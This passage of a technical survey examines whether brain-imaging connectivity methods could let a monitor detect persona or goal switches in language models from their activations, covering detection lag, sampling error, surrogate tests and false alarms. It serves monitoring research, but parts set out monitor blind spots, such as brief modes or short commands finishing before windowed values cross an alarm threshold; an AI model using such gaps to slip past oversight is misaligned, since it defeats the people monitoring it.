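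The value rises in a straight line and reaches the midpoint, 0.4, after 128 tokens, or about 96 words. It would take 192 tokens to reach an alarm threshold of 0.5. The lag to the midpoint is half the window for a jump of any size, so a model could issue several short commands before the windowed value had moved halfway.

A brief mode may end before the value reaches the threshold. If the model returned to its old mode after 100 tokens, the expected value would peak at about 0.36. A large step between windows adds further delay, because a monitor that updates its estimate every 64 tokens can detect a threshold crossing up to 63 tokens late.

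Researchers who analyse a finished scan can avoid much of this lag by assigning each window's value to the middle of the window. A monitor can't do this for the current token, because half the window would lie in the future. Clustering can also produce a false state. As the windowed value rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it passes through 0.4, and if a cluster centre lies there, the results will include a brief third state.

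Giving recent tokens more weight shortens the lag. An *exponentially weighted* average multiplies the weight of all earlier tokens by a constant *λ*, slightly below 1, each time a new token arrives. Its expected value *k* tokens after the same jump is 0.6 − 0.4*λ*<sup>*k*</sup>. If the tokens were independent, *λ* = 255/257 would make the estimate about as precise as a 256-token window.

| Tokens since the jump | 0 | 64 | 128 | 192 | 256 |
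|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-token window | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Exponential weights | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The weighted estimate passes the midpoint of the jump after 89 tokens, compared with 128 for the window, but it takes longer to cover 90 percent of the jump, 295 tokens compared with 231. Exponential weights therefore suit a monitor that can use a low threshold.

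For brain scans, Preti and colleagues prefer *tapered* windows, which give less weight to observations near the edges, so an outlier causes a smaller jump when it enters or leaves the window. A symmetrical taper is a poor choice for a monitor because it gives the least weight to the newest tokens. Preti and colleagues also describe methods that adapt the window to the data. One searches the recording for points where connectivity changes and estimates connectivity between those points. Another starts with a short window and lengthens it until the data inside no longer look stationary. This would suit a monitor because it could use a long window during a steady mode and a short one after a switch.

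### Co-activation patterns

*Co-activation pattern* analysis clusters single observations instead of windows. For a language model, each observation would be the values of all the components at one token. K-means groups similar observations, and the centre of each group is a pattern in which certain components are high or low together. An early version for brain scans used only the images taken when one chosen region was especially active, while later versions use every image.

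Each label depends on a single token, so the method needs no window of tokens. Torabi and colleagues classify it as first-order and note that it ignores the order of the observations, so shuffling the tokens would not change the patterns. They compute a pattern's connectivity matrix by multiplying every entry of its centre by every other entry. Two components that are both above average, or both below, then count as positively connected.

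The method can miss a change in correlation. In the earlier example with two channels, the correlation was +0.6 over the first four tokens and −0.6 over the last four. If k-means sorts the eight tokens into four groups as tightly as possible, it pairs token 1 with 5, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 8. Each half of the recording then contains every pattern once, so the pattern counts are the same in both halves even though the correlation reversed. Finer groups could separate "both high" from "one high, one low", but k-means is not guaranteed to find that division.

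In a language model, single-token patterns would probably depend on the kind of token, such as punctuation, code or a name. A mode switch might then appear as a change in how often each pattern occurs. A monitor would have to count patterns over a stretch of text to measure this, so it would again need a window and would detect the switch late. Averaging activations over each sentence or turn before computing the patterns would remove much of the variation between kinds of token, but also hide any coordination between components within that span.

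### Hidden Markov models and switching dynamical systems

A *hidden Markov model* treats the data as the output of a process that moves among unobserved states. For an observation *x<sub>t</sub>* and a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, a common version assumes

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i)=T_{ij}, \qquad x_t \mid s_t=k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each state has its own average activity, *μ<sub>k</sub>*, and covariance matrix, *Σ<sub>k</sub>*, which determines the correlations. The probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is *T<sub>ij</sub>*. To fit the model, an algorithm estimates the probability of each state at every observation, uses those probabilities to update *μ<sub>k</sub>*, *Σ<sub>k</sub>* and *T<sub>ij</sub>*, and repeats.

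The probability of staying in a state depends on the unit of time. A state with staying probability *p* lasts 1/(1 − *p*) observations on average, so a mode that lasts about 1,000 tokens has a staying probability of 0.999 per token. If the same stretch contains 50 sentences or 10 turns, the probability is 0.98 per sentence or 0.9 per turn.

Researchers have tracked states turn by turn, but without looking at connectivity. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) follows emotional tone through 57 clinical consultations, with one observation per utterance. In its simpler model, states lasted 3.04 utterances on average. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses two visible states instead of hidden ones, defined by whether a model shows a certain behaviour in a turn. If the probabilities of staying in the two states add up to more than 1, the behaviour is more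 likely after a turn that contained it than after one that didn't. The open models generally met this condition, so their behaviour carried over between turns.

A hidden Markov model that already knows the states can respond faster than a window. Take the jump from 0.2 to 0.6 again, with both series standardised and normally distributed. If Σ<sub>0</sub> and Σ<sub>1</sub> are the covariance matrices before and after the jump, each new token adds on average

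$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_1)-2+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma_1}\right]\approx 0.12$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the new state. About 58 tokens of such evidence would overturn odds of 1,000 to 1 against a switch. But this assumes that the observer knows both correlations exactly and that tokens are independent within a state. If neighbouring activations resemble each other, the model counts much the same evidence repeatedly and becomes too confident.

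If the states of a hidden Markov model can differ in both their averages and their covariances, a change in the averages can produce a new state even when connectivity stays the same. A researcher who wants to isolate connectivity should require all states to share the same averages and variances, so that only the correlations can differ.

A *switching dynamical system* defines each state by how the activations move from one observation to the next:

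$$x_{t+1} = A_{s_t}x_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma_{s_t})$$

The matrix *A* describes how each component's next value depends on all the current values, *b* is a constant push in one direction, and *ε* is noise with covariance *Σ*. Two states that differ only in *b* can have the same correlations but different levels of activity. *A* and *Σ* contain information about how components depend on each other, but a researcher would have to compare them between states to show that connectivity had changed.

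For both kinds of model, the usual procedure for finding the states uses the whole recording, so later sentences can determine which state it assigns to earlier ones. A monitor has to estimate the state from the text so far, so published state sequences may look cleaner than those a monitor could produce in real time.

### Changing synchrony

Synchrony measures test whether series rise and fall at the same moments, regardless of the size of their swings. The researcher filters each series to keep a narrow band of frequencies and then computes its *phase*, an angle *θ* that records where the series is in its current cycle. The *Kuramoto order parameter* summarises the agreement among *N* series at time *t*:

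$$R(t)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{i}\theta_i(t)}\right|$$

The formula represents each phase as an arrow of length 1 and takes the length of the average arrow. The result is 1 if all the series are at the same point in their cycles and close to 0 if their phases are spread evenly. The formula gives one value per observation, but the filter needs neighbouring observations to estimate each phase.

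The method assumes that the series have a rhythm regular enough for phase to be meaningful. In brain scans, physiology helps researchers choose the frequency band. For a language model, frequency is measured in cycles per token. A band from 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token keeps rhythms that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens, about the length of a clause or a sentence, so synchrony in this band could partly reflect punctuation. With one observation per sentence, the same band would cover rhythms that repeat every 7 to 20 sentences, and with one per turn, it would require a very long conversation.

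*Time-frequency* methods measure how strongly two series move together at each of many frequencies. They use short stretches of data for fast rhythms and long ones for slow rhythms, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a single window. But they produce a separate curve for every pair of components at each frequency, and they still take a long time to detect changes in slow rhythms.

### Tests on brain data

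Testing whether a method recovers states requires data in which the states are known. Shakil, Lee and Keilholz, in *Identification of state transitions and durations in resting-state functional connectivity*, made such data from real scans taken every 0.645 seconds. They built networks of seven nodes whose correlations changed abruptly at chosen points. In some networks each state lasted 50, 100 or 200 scans, and in one the durations varied. They computed sliding-window correlations and clustered them into five states.

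The method worked when the window was as long as each state and moved one scan at a time. When the window moved by a quarter of its length instead, clustering no longer found the transitions and got the durations right 75 percent of the time. Halving the window from 100 scans to 50 put the apparent transitions halfway between the true ones.

The windowed correlation's success when windows and states are equally long may be due more to how they line up than to the method's sensitivity. If every state lasts 100 scans, a 100-scan window covers a single state only when its edges line up with two change points, so the correlation changes slope at exactly those points. With a 50-scan window, the correlation starts changing halfway between change points if the researcher labels each window by its first scan, or finishes changing there if they label it by its last. Someone building a monitor couldn't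 match the window to the modes in this way, because they wouldn't know in advance how long each mode would last.

Shakil, Lee and Keilholz (2016) also varied the noise, filtering and sampling rate in a fuller study, *Evaluation of sliding window correlation performance for characterizing dynamic functional connectivity*. Window length and step size mattered most, followed by noise and filtering, while the sampling rate mattered little. Tapered windows were less sensitive to transitions than rectangular ones, possibly because the simulated transitions were so sharp. Overall, the windows estimated the correlation within each state poorly, and clustering didn't reliably find the transitions unless the window was about as long as the state.

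Torabi and colleagues compared seven methods on real scans of 395 people at rest, for which the true states are unknown. The methods included sliding windows with and without clustering, co-activation patterns, two hidden Markov models and a time-frequency method. Each produced a series of connectivity matrices for 96 brain regions. The rank correlation between two methods' results averaged only 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across pairs of methods.

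They also compared how much the estimate for each connection changed over time within one method with how much it differed between methods at one moment. The variance between methods was on average 0.95 times the variance over time, so choosing another method could change the result about as much as looking at another part of the scan. The methods agreed less on when a connection strengthened and weakened than on which regions were connected at a given time, which is discouraging for a detector because it depends on timing.

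Some of this disagreement comes from the design of the methods. Five of the seven had to describe everybody's scans with the same 12 states, while the other two could produce a different matrix for every window. Some also used only first-order statistics. Agreement would not have proved the methods right, since methods with similar assumptions can make the same mistakes. Anyone who reports a result from a single method should still know how much it might depend on that choice. Only four of the 62 earlier studies that Torabi and colleagues reviewed had used more than one method.

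Results are more encouraging in studies of people doing known tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett cite a 2015 study by Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues as evidence that connectivity can help distinguish which task a person is doing. *Decoding the dynamic perception of risk and speed using naturalistic stimuli* cites earlier work in which windows of 30 to 60 seconds gave robust results for cognitive states. With one image every two seconds, each window contains only 15 to 30 observations. A classifier can combine thousands of connections, so it may identify a task even if each correlation is imprecise.

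Classifying tasks this way is easier than detecting modes, because the researcher knows which tasks to expect and can train the classifier on labelled examples. There is also some evidence on spontaneous states, which are harder to detect. Damaraju et al. (2020) describe earlier work in which connectivity states in awake people corresponded to distinct patterns of electrical brain activity, with eyes open and with eyes closed, so an independent measurement gives the states some support. For a language model, the equivalent would be the model's answers in a copy of the conversation, which show the mode independently of activations.

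### Synchrony in GPT-2

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) is the closest attempt to measure changing connectivity in a language model. The researchers used GPT-2-medium, an old model with 345 million parameters, to generate 15 sequences of 256 tokens in each of five conditions. The intact model answered reasoning prompts in one condition, repeated a phrase in another, and answered the reasoning prompts with much more random word choice in a third. In the other two, it answered the reasoning prompts after the researchers removed attention heads or added noise to the weights in its last four layers.

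They recorded 128 entries of the hidden state, 32 from each of four layers, and standardised each entry. Their index gives equal weight to two measures. The first estimates how strongly each entry's fluctuations persist over stretches of 4 to 32 tokens. It does not measure connectivity, because it treats every entry separately. The second, *metastability*, measures changing synchrony as the standard deviation of *R*(*t*) over the run, in the band from 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token.

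| Condition | Index | Metastability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.411 | 0.041 |
| Repetition | −0.575 | 0.039 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random word choice | −0.194 | 0.040 |
| Reasoning prompts, heads removed | 0.167 | 0.039 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights | 0.191 | 0.040 |

The condition explained 18 percent of the variance in the index. After correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning differed significantly only from the condition with very random word choice, by 1.82 standard deviations. The distributions overlapped, and Ugail and Howard interpret them as continuous variation rather than separate states. The published statistics are also inconsistent. The means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a *t* value of about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48.

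There is a more basic problem with metastability. Even if 128 series had completely unrelated phases, *R*(*t*) would fluctuate by chance, with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4-\pi}{4N}} = \sqrt{\frac{4-\pi}{512}} \approx 0.041$$

All five conditions gave values between 0.039 and 0.041, so the synchrony among the recorded entries varied about as much as it would have if they had been unrelated. The small differences between conditions might still be real, but these values provide no evidence of coordination among the entries.

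In some comparisons, the recorded layers come before the damaged ones, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing the words that the model went on to read. The index describes a whole run, and Ugail and Howard standardise its parts against all 75 runs, so locating a switch within a conversation would require a different design.

### Switching states in reasoning models

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching dynamical system to the activations of eight language models as they reasoned in writing. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 texts and reduced it to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance. A model with four switching states explained 68 percent of the variance in the next hidden state on texts not used for fitting, compared with 51 percent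 for a single linear rule.

This supports the idea that activations follow different rules at different times. But it measures how well a system predicts the path of the activations, not whether correlations between components change. The texts were also short, with roughly four transitions between sentences per text (about 40,000 in total), so they provide little evidence about states that last for many turns.

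A second experiment used longer texts and a change that resembles a mode switch. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into the written reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and followed about 3,000 texts for around 50 sentences each. At every step they asked the model whether the false claim was true. The model usually either kept rejecting the claim or moved sharply towards accepting it, sometimes after resisting at first. A switching system with three states predicted the final answer correctly 88 percent of the time for Llama and 85 percent for Gemma. The paper gives baseline accuracies of 62 to 78 percent in the text but 52 to 68 percent in the table, and the switching system did better than both.

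This is useful evidence that a model's internal path can change abruptly within one text. However, the change was in a belief, and the prediction was about where the text would end up. Carson and Reisizadeh did not report how many tokens passed between the change and its detection. An observer without access to activations could also have followed the change through the model's answers to the repeated question.

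In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a similar system to compare ordinary models with versions trained to reason. They ran models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of problems, most of them mathematical, and took one activation vector per sentence from a single layer. Before fitting the states, they trained an encoder to compress these vectors so that neighbouring sentences had similar codes.

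The reasoning versions moved between states in a more structured way in all four pairs of models. The probability of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama-8B but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for Qwen-14B. A probability between 0.77 and 0.82 corresponds to an average stay of only about four to six sentences.

Training an encoder to make neighbouring sentences similar could itself create persistent states. Harrasse and colleagues checked this by training the encoder on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences, and the difference between the two kinds of model remained. When they shuffled the sentences, the states became much less persistent and predicted the next activation worse than a single linear rule. The states therefore depend on the order of the text, unlike co-activation patterns.

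The states were also useful before an answer was complete. The researchers generated four partial answers up to a quarter of the length limit, scored them partly by their states, and continued the best one. Together with some extra attempts, this procedure beat *self-consistency*, which takes the most common of several answers, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The score combined several factors, so the gain doesn't show how much the states contributed.

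The states correspond to stages of solving a problem, such as setting it up or checking a result. A model can pass through these stages without changing its persona or goal, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every transition would produce mostly false alarms. To find modes, the monitor would have to look for states that change more slowly, perhaps by modelling how the sequence of stages changes. Harrasse and colleagues, like Carson and Reisizadeh, model the path of the activations and do not measure connectivity.

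### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test of time-resolved connectivity on persona or goal switches in long conversations. The existing studies each lack some part of such a test. Li and colleagues pool text from many sources, Niyigaba and colleagues correlate heads across questions, and Lu and colleagues use average activations.

The recordings in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) come close to what such a test would need. The researchers replayed a long interaction between language models and, in rounds spread across it, measured the size of every attention head's output at each token. In the later layers, some heads became more active and others less. The analysis was first-order because it estimated a separate trend for each head, but a researcher could use the same kind of recordings to compute correlations between heads.

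Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through a run in a simulated fund, so their setup would provide switches at known steps. A researcher could fit two hidden Markov models with the same number of states to the same head recordings, letting only the averages differ between states in one model and only the correlations in the other. Both would estimate the current state from the text so far. If the model based on averages identified the new goal as quickly and reliably as the one based on correlations, connectivity would have added nothing in that setting. If the model based on correlations did better, the researcher should repeat the comparison with a different method, such as exponentially weighted correlations, before concluding that the connectivity had changed.

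## Sampling error: apparent changes where nothing has changed

The third step in the case for a detector is that an observer can estimate a change in connectivity from a short stretch of text. *Can sliding-window correlations reveal dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI?* (Hindriks, Adhikari and colleagues, 2016) compares making such an estimate to measuring the speed of an approaching car with a laser gun. Because the gun is imperfect, its readings vary even if the driver holds a constant speed. Likewise, the measured correlation between two series varies from window to window even if the underlying relation is constant.

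This variation is larger when there are fewer observations. If a window contains *n* independent observations and the true correlation is *ρ*, the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about (1 − *ρ*²)/√*n*. *On spurious and real fluctuations of dynamic functional connectivity during rest* (Leonardi and Van De Ville, 2014) reports that a correlation must exceed 0.25 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level with 60 observations, and 0.63 with ten. With the ten-token windows of the Gemini probes, about one pair of unrelated heads in seven would show a correlation stronger than ±0.5, even if every token were an independent observation.

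### Slow fluctuations and short windows

Windowed correlations can also fluctuate without any randomness. Leonardi and Van De Ville show this with two sine waves that have the same frequency and a fixed offset. Over complete cycles, their correlation is the cosine of the offset. Over a window shorter than a cycle, the correlation depends on where the window falls, because both waves rise together in some places and one falls while the other rises in others.

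Suppose the activity of two heads follows a 512-token cycle, with one head an eighth of a cycle ahead of the other. Their true correlation is 0.71. A 512-token window gives this value wherever it is placed, but a 128-token window gives values from −0.60 to 0.99, depending on where in the cycle it falls. An observer using the shorter window would report large swings in connectivity, even though the relation between the heads never changes.

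Leonardi and Van De Ville therefore recommend a window *w* at least as long as the slowest cycle in the data:

$$w \ge \frac{1}{f_{\min}}$$

Here *f*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest frequency present. This is the reasoning behind the minimum window length that Preti and colleagues use.

Filtering out slower cycles to satisfy this rule does not necessarily remove slow changes in connectivity. If one of two identical waves is multiplied by a much slower wave, their correlation swings between +1 and −1 at the slower wave's frequency, although neither series contains that frequency and it appears only in their product. Averaging over the window does remove changes that are faster than the window.

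### How many observations a window contains

Neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and topic, so a head's activity at one token partly predicts its activity at the next. The *autocorrelation* at lag *k* is the correlation between a series and itself *k* tokens earlier. The higher it is, the less new information each token adds.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured autocorrelation in five open models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They standardised each layer's activation vectors and averaged the dot product between vectors a given number of tokens apart. Deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation at every distance, probably because they represent more abstract features, such as the topic, which apply to longer stretches of text. Removing persistent features from the activations reduced the autocorrelation.

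Part of the increase in autocorrelation with depth does not affect a windowed correlation. In the deepest layers, autocorrelation levelled off well above zero across the whole text. Shuffling the tokens did not change that level, so it came from an offset shared by all the tokens of a text. Once the researchers subtracted each text's average, autocorrelation grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off. The Pearson formula also subtracts the average, so the corrected result is more relevant to a detector. However, it describes whole layers, and single heads may have more or less autocorrelation.

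The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the autocorrelated ones. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, compare several ways to estimate it. The simplest, which Bartlett proposed in 1935, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

where *a* and *b* are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two series. If both are 0.9, then *ab* is 0.81, and 256 tokens are worth 256 × 0.19/1.81, or about 27 independent observations.

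To turn this into a margin of error, researchers usually apply *Fisher's transformation*, which replaces *r* with arctanh *r*. The result is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). *Assessing time series correlation significance* warns that this is overconfident when successive observations depend on each other, so *n* should be the effective sample size. For a measured correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent interval on the transformed scale is

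$$\operatorname{arctanh}(0.3) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{27-3}} \approx 0.31 \pm 0.40$$

Converted back, it runs from about −0.09 to 0.61. The observer could not tell whether the two heads were unrelated or strongly correlated.

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | Effective size of 256 tokens | 95% interval around a measured 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0.18 to 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
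| 0.9 | 27 | −0.09 to 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 13 | −0.30 to 0.73 |

The 0.9 is illustrative, and a researcher would have to measure the actual value for each head. Bartlett's formula also assumes that the true correlation is zero. Afyouni and colleagues derive a more general formula, which gives the same effective sample size for correlated series if both have the same autocorrelation and the correlation between them fades with lag at the same rate as the autocorrelation. Otherwise the interval is only a rough guide.

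The formula further assumes that autocorrelation decays exponentially, so that a value of 0.9 at lag 1 falls to 0.35 at lag 10 and 0.005 at lag 50. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that data with a hierarchical structure, such as language, typically show a slower decay that follows a power law. For any pattern of decay, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)a_k b_k}$$

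where *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are the autocorrelations at lag *k*. If both start at 0.9 and fall with the fourth root of the lag, they are still 0.51 at lag 10 and 0.34 at lag 50. In that case, 256 tokens are worth only about eight independent observations, even though the lag-one value is the same.

Afyouni and colleagues show the effect of ignoring autocorrelation by correlating one brain region in one person with 114 regions in a different person. The two people were scanned separately at rest, so a 5 percent test should flag about six regions by chance. The ordinary test flagged 40, but only three remained after correction for autocorrelation. A researcher could run the same check on a language model by correlating heads recorded on one text with heads recorded on an unrelated text. If the lag-one autocorrelation were 0.9 and the researcher treated 256 tokens as independent,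 more than half the pairs would appear significant.

Detecting a change in correlation takes more data than measuring one correlation, because both the old and the new value are uncertain. Suppose an observer compares one pair of heads in two separate windows, using a test with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. With autocorrelation of 0.9, detecting a jump from 0.2 to 0.6 requires about 650 tokens in each window, and detecting a change from 0.3 to 0.4 requires about 11,500. So a single pair could reveal a large change in a mode that lasts for hundreds of tokens, but it could not catch a short command.

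### Whether connectivity varies at all

Most brain studies look for evidence that connectivity varied at some point during a scan, without trying to locate a particular switch. The usual measure is the variance of the windowed correlations. Hindriks and colleagues show why this is hard to interpret. For independent observations, non-overlapping windows of *K* observations and an average correlation of zero, the expected variance is approximately

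$$E[\kappa^2] \approx \frac{1}{K} + \eta^2$$

where *η* is the standard deviation of the true correlation over time. The term 1/*K* is sampling error. With 30 observations per window, a constant correlation produces measured values with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the true correlation varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, this rises only to 0.27. Someone who has just a few windows can't reliably distinguish 0.18 from 0.27.

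Hindriks and colleagues simulated such a case and detected the changing connectivity in about 15 percent of five-minute scans and about 50 percent of 50-minute scans. The longer scans contained 1,500 independent images. Getting as many independent observations from a language model would take about 14,000 tokens at a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. The best window was roughly a third as long as the typical cycle of the changes, but a researcher doesn't know the length of that cycle in advance. A more elaborate statistic did no better overall, so Hindriks and colleagues attribute the problem to the windowed correlations themselves.

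They then analysed real scans from three anaesthetised macaques, with 25 sessions each, and 24 people, with two sessions each. No pair of regions showed significant changes in connectivity in any single session, or even after averaging over sessions. Evidence appeared only when the researchers also averaged over all of a region's connections. Connectivity then varied significantly for 213 of 436 regions in one macaque and for all 66 regions in the human data. Connectivity apparently varied, but a single session contained too little information to show which connections changed.

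According to Laumann and colleagues, the difficulty arises because the variance of a correlation is a fourth-order statistic. The amount of data needed to estimate a statistic grows quickly with its order. For a normally distributed variable, estimating the kurtosis, a fourth-order measure of how heavy the tails are, takes about 24 times as many observations as estimating the mean with the same standard error.

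They also simulated pairs of series with the same frequency content as real brain scans. With less than two minutes of data, the 95 percent intervals for true correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 overlapped. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes, but the median amount of data per person was eight minutes in their survey of 204 studies from 2022 and early 2023. For a pair of heads with lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, separating 0.1 from 0.3 by the same criterion would take about 3,300 tokens.

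The fourth-order argument does not apply in full to every detector. If the correlations in two modes have already been measured, a monitor only has to compare which set fits the latest text better, so it needs second-order estimates but not their variance. A monitor that looks for any unusual fluctuation also needs an estimate of how much correlations normally vary. Data from many earlier conversations could make that estimate more accurate, but would not reduce the sampling error in the correlations measured from the current window.

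### Half a million chances of a false alarm

If every correlation between the heads of Llama-3.1-8B were constant, a correctly calibrated 5 percent test for change would still flag about 26,000 of the 523,776 pairs. These errors would be concentrated in some windows. Each head belongs to 1,023 pairs, so a chance fluctuation in one head can affect many correlations at once and look like a coordinated change.

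A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 27 effective observations, a pair would then need a correlation of about ±0.80 to count as significant, compared with ±0.38 for a single test. The correction would prevent most false alarms but also hide all but the strongest relations.

### Two kinds of surrogate data

Researchers often use *surrogate data*, artificial series that share chosen properties of the real ones, to find out how much a measure would fluctuate if nothing had changed. They generate many surrogates, compute the measure on each, and check whether the real value is unusually large. Savva, Mitsis and Matsopoulos (2019), in *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting-state fMRI*, made 250 surrogates for each person. If fewer than 5 percent of the surrogates fluctuate as much as the real data, researchers reject the *null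 hypothesis*, the assumption built into the surrogates.

A common way to make surrogates is *phase randomisation*. The researcher uses a Fourier transform to express each series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. They then add a random angle to the phase at each frequency and convert the waves back into a series. Because the amplitudes stay the same, each surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original, apart from effects at the ends of the recording.

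The choice of angles determines what the test can show. Let *X<sub>k</sub>* and *Y<sub>k</sub>* be the Fourier coefficients of two series at frequency *k*, complex numbers that combine amplitude and phase. If the researcher adds the same random angle *φ<sub>k</sub>* to both, then

$$\left(X_k e^{\mathrm{i}\varphi_k}\right)\overline{\left(Y_k e^{\mathrm{i}\varphi_k}\right)} = X_k\overline{Y_k}$$

The bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase, so the added angles cancel. The correlation over the whole recording depends on the sum of these products, so it stays the same, as do the correlations at different lags. Any systematic change in the relation over time disappears. *Neuronal Cascades Shape Whole-Brain Functional Dynamics at Rest* describes the same effect in brain data, where coherent bursts of activity move to other times and average connectivity is preserved,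 but coherent fluctuations around it are lost. Surrogates with shared phases therefore test whether connectivity changes over time.

If the researcher instead draws separate angles for each series, the angles no longer cancel and the products point in random directions. Each series keeps its own autocorrelation, but the average correlation between them falls to about zero. These surrogates test whether *any* connectivity exists, and Hindriks and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using them to test whether it changes.

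Windowed correlations fluctuate less when the true correlation is strong. With 27 effective observations, their standard deviation is about 0.19 when the true correlation is zero and 0.14 when it is 0.5. A researcher who compared a pair correlated at around 0.5 with uncorrelated surrogates would therefore expect too much fluctuation and could miss a real change.

Surrogates that omit autocorrelation cause the opposite error. *Surrogate data analyses of the energy landscape analysis of resting-state brain activity* includes a null model that keeps only the covariances between regions and treats successive observations as independent. For unrelated heads measured over 256 tokens, such a model would predict that their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If autocorrelation raised the true standard deviation to 0.19, the researcher would mistake ordinary sampling error for changing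 connectivity.

Another way to make surrogates is to fit an *autoregressive model*, which predicts each value from earlier values of all the series. Savva and colleagues start each surrogate with a short stretch of real data, then repeatedly apply the model and add a prediction error drawn at random from the real recording. They model all the regions together, because fitting each pair separately can produce many false positives. Unlike phase randomisation, this method requires fitting, which would be difficult for all the heads of a language model. Even an autoregressive model that uses only the previous token would have 1,024 coefficients per head, and a conversation of fewer than about 1,000 tokens would be too short to determine them.

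### What a rejected null means for text

Surrogates with shared phases test a broader assumption than constant connectivity. They represent a stationary process whose values are approximately normally distributed, because a sum of many waves with random phases tends towards a normal distribution. Hindriks and colleagues point out that a recording can be non-stationary even if its correlations never change, for example because the variance of one series changes. Rejecting this null hypothesis therefore shows that the data differ from that kind of process, but a researcher still has to show that a change in connectivity is the reason.

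Activations can differ from it in both respects. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that a few tokens, including the first in every text, have activation vectors 10 to 100 times longer than those of other tokens. Suppose two unrelated series both reach 30 standard deviations at the same token. Their correlation in a 256-token window jumps from about zero to 0.78 when that token enters the window and falls back when it leaves. Phase randomisation spreads the spike over the whole series, so the surrogates show no such jump and the test rejects the null.

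Researchers can reduce this problem with surrogates that also preserve the distribution of values. *Improved dynamic connection detection power in estimated dynamic functional connectivity* uses this method on brain scans. Researchers can also limit extreme values before computing correlations. Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped activations at the 5th and 95th percentiles and found that this did not alter their main results.

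Non-stationarity is harder to avoid. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared activations from two language models on ordinary text with a stationary surrogate. The autocorrelation of the real activations depended on the position in the text, while the surrogate's was nearly constant. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew as the text went on. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation. None of this required a change of persona or goal, so even a steady conversation is likely to fail a sensitive test of stationarity.

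Neuroscientists are still working out which property distinguishes real brain scans from phase-randomised ones. *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity* (Matsui, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that resting brain activity is close to normally distributed but not stationary. Even if that answers the question for brains, it doesn't for language models, because their activations have extreme values that could also make real data differ from phase-randomised data.

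The best null for a mode detector is probably a collection of real conversations in which the mode stays the same. These would contain the extreme tokens, slow decay and position effects of ordinary text, so researchers would not have to model them. Neuroscientists rarely have such a collection, because they don't know when a resting person's mental state is constant. With a language model, researchers can generate thousands of conversations and use test questions to confirm that the mode has not changed. Surrogates would still help explain why a measure fluctuates.

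Failing to reject the null is also weak evidence, because the test usually missed real changes in the simulated five-minute scans.

### Pooling, fewer dimensions and state models

A detector doesn't have to rely on one pair of heads. Averaging over many pairs reduces sampling error, provided that their errors are not too closely related. If each of *m* correlations has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and any two errors correlate at *c*, the error of the average is

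$$\sigma\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{m}}$$

If each pair's error has a standard deviation of *σ* = 0.19 and the errors of different pairs have a correlation of *c* = 0.1, the average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06. Using more pairs would hardly help, because the errors they share do not average out. Averaging also requires the pairs to change in the same direction, unless the detector learns their directions from labelled examples. In the sandbagging experiment, some connections within groups of heads weakened while others between groups strengthened, so a simple average over all pairs could have missed the change.

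Reducing the number of series produces fewer false alarms. If a researcher summarises the heads with ten components, there are only 45 pairs, and a 5 percent test flags about two by chance. With 27 effective observations, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold falls from ±0.80 to ±0.58. But each correlation is as uncertain as before if the components have the same autocorrelation as the heads. Laumann and colleagues found that changing connectivity could still be hard to measure reliably even after reducing dimensions. The researcher should also choose the components using separate conversations, because choosing those that happen to fluctuate most would increase false alarms again.

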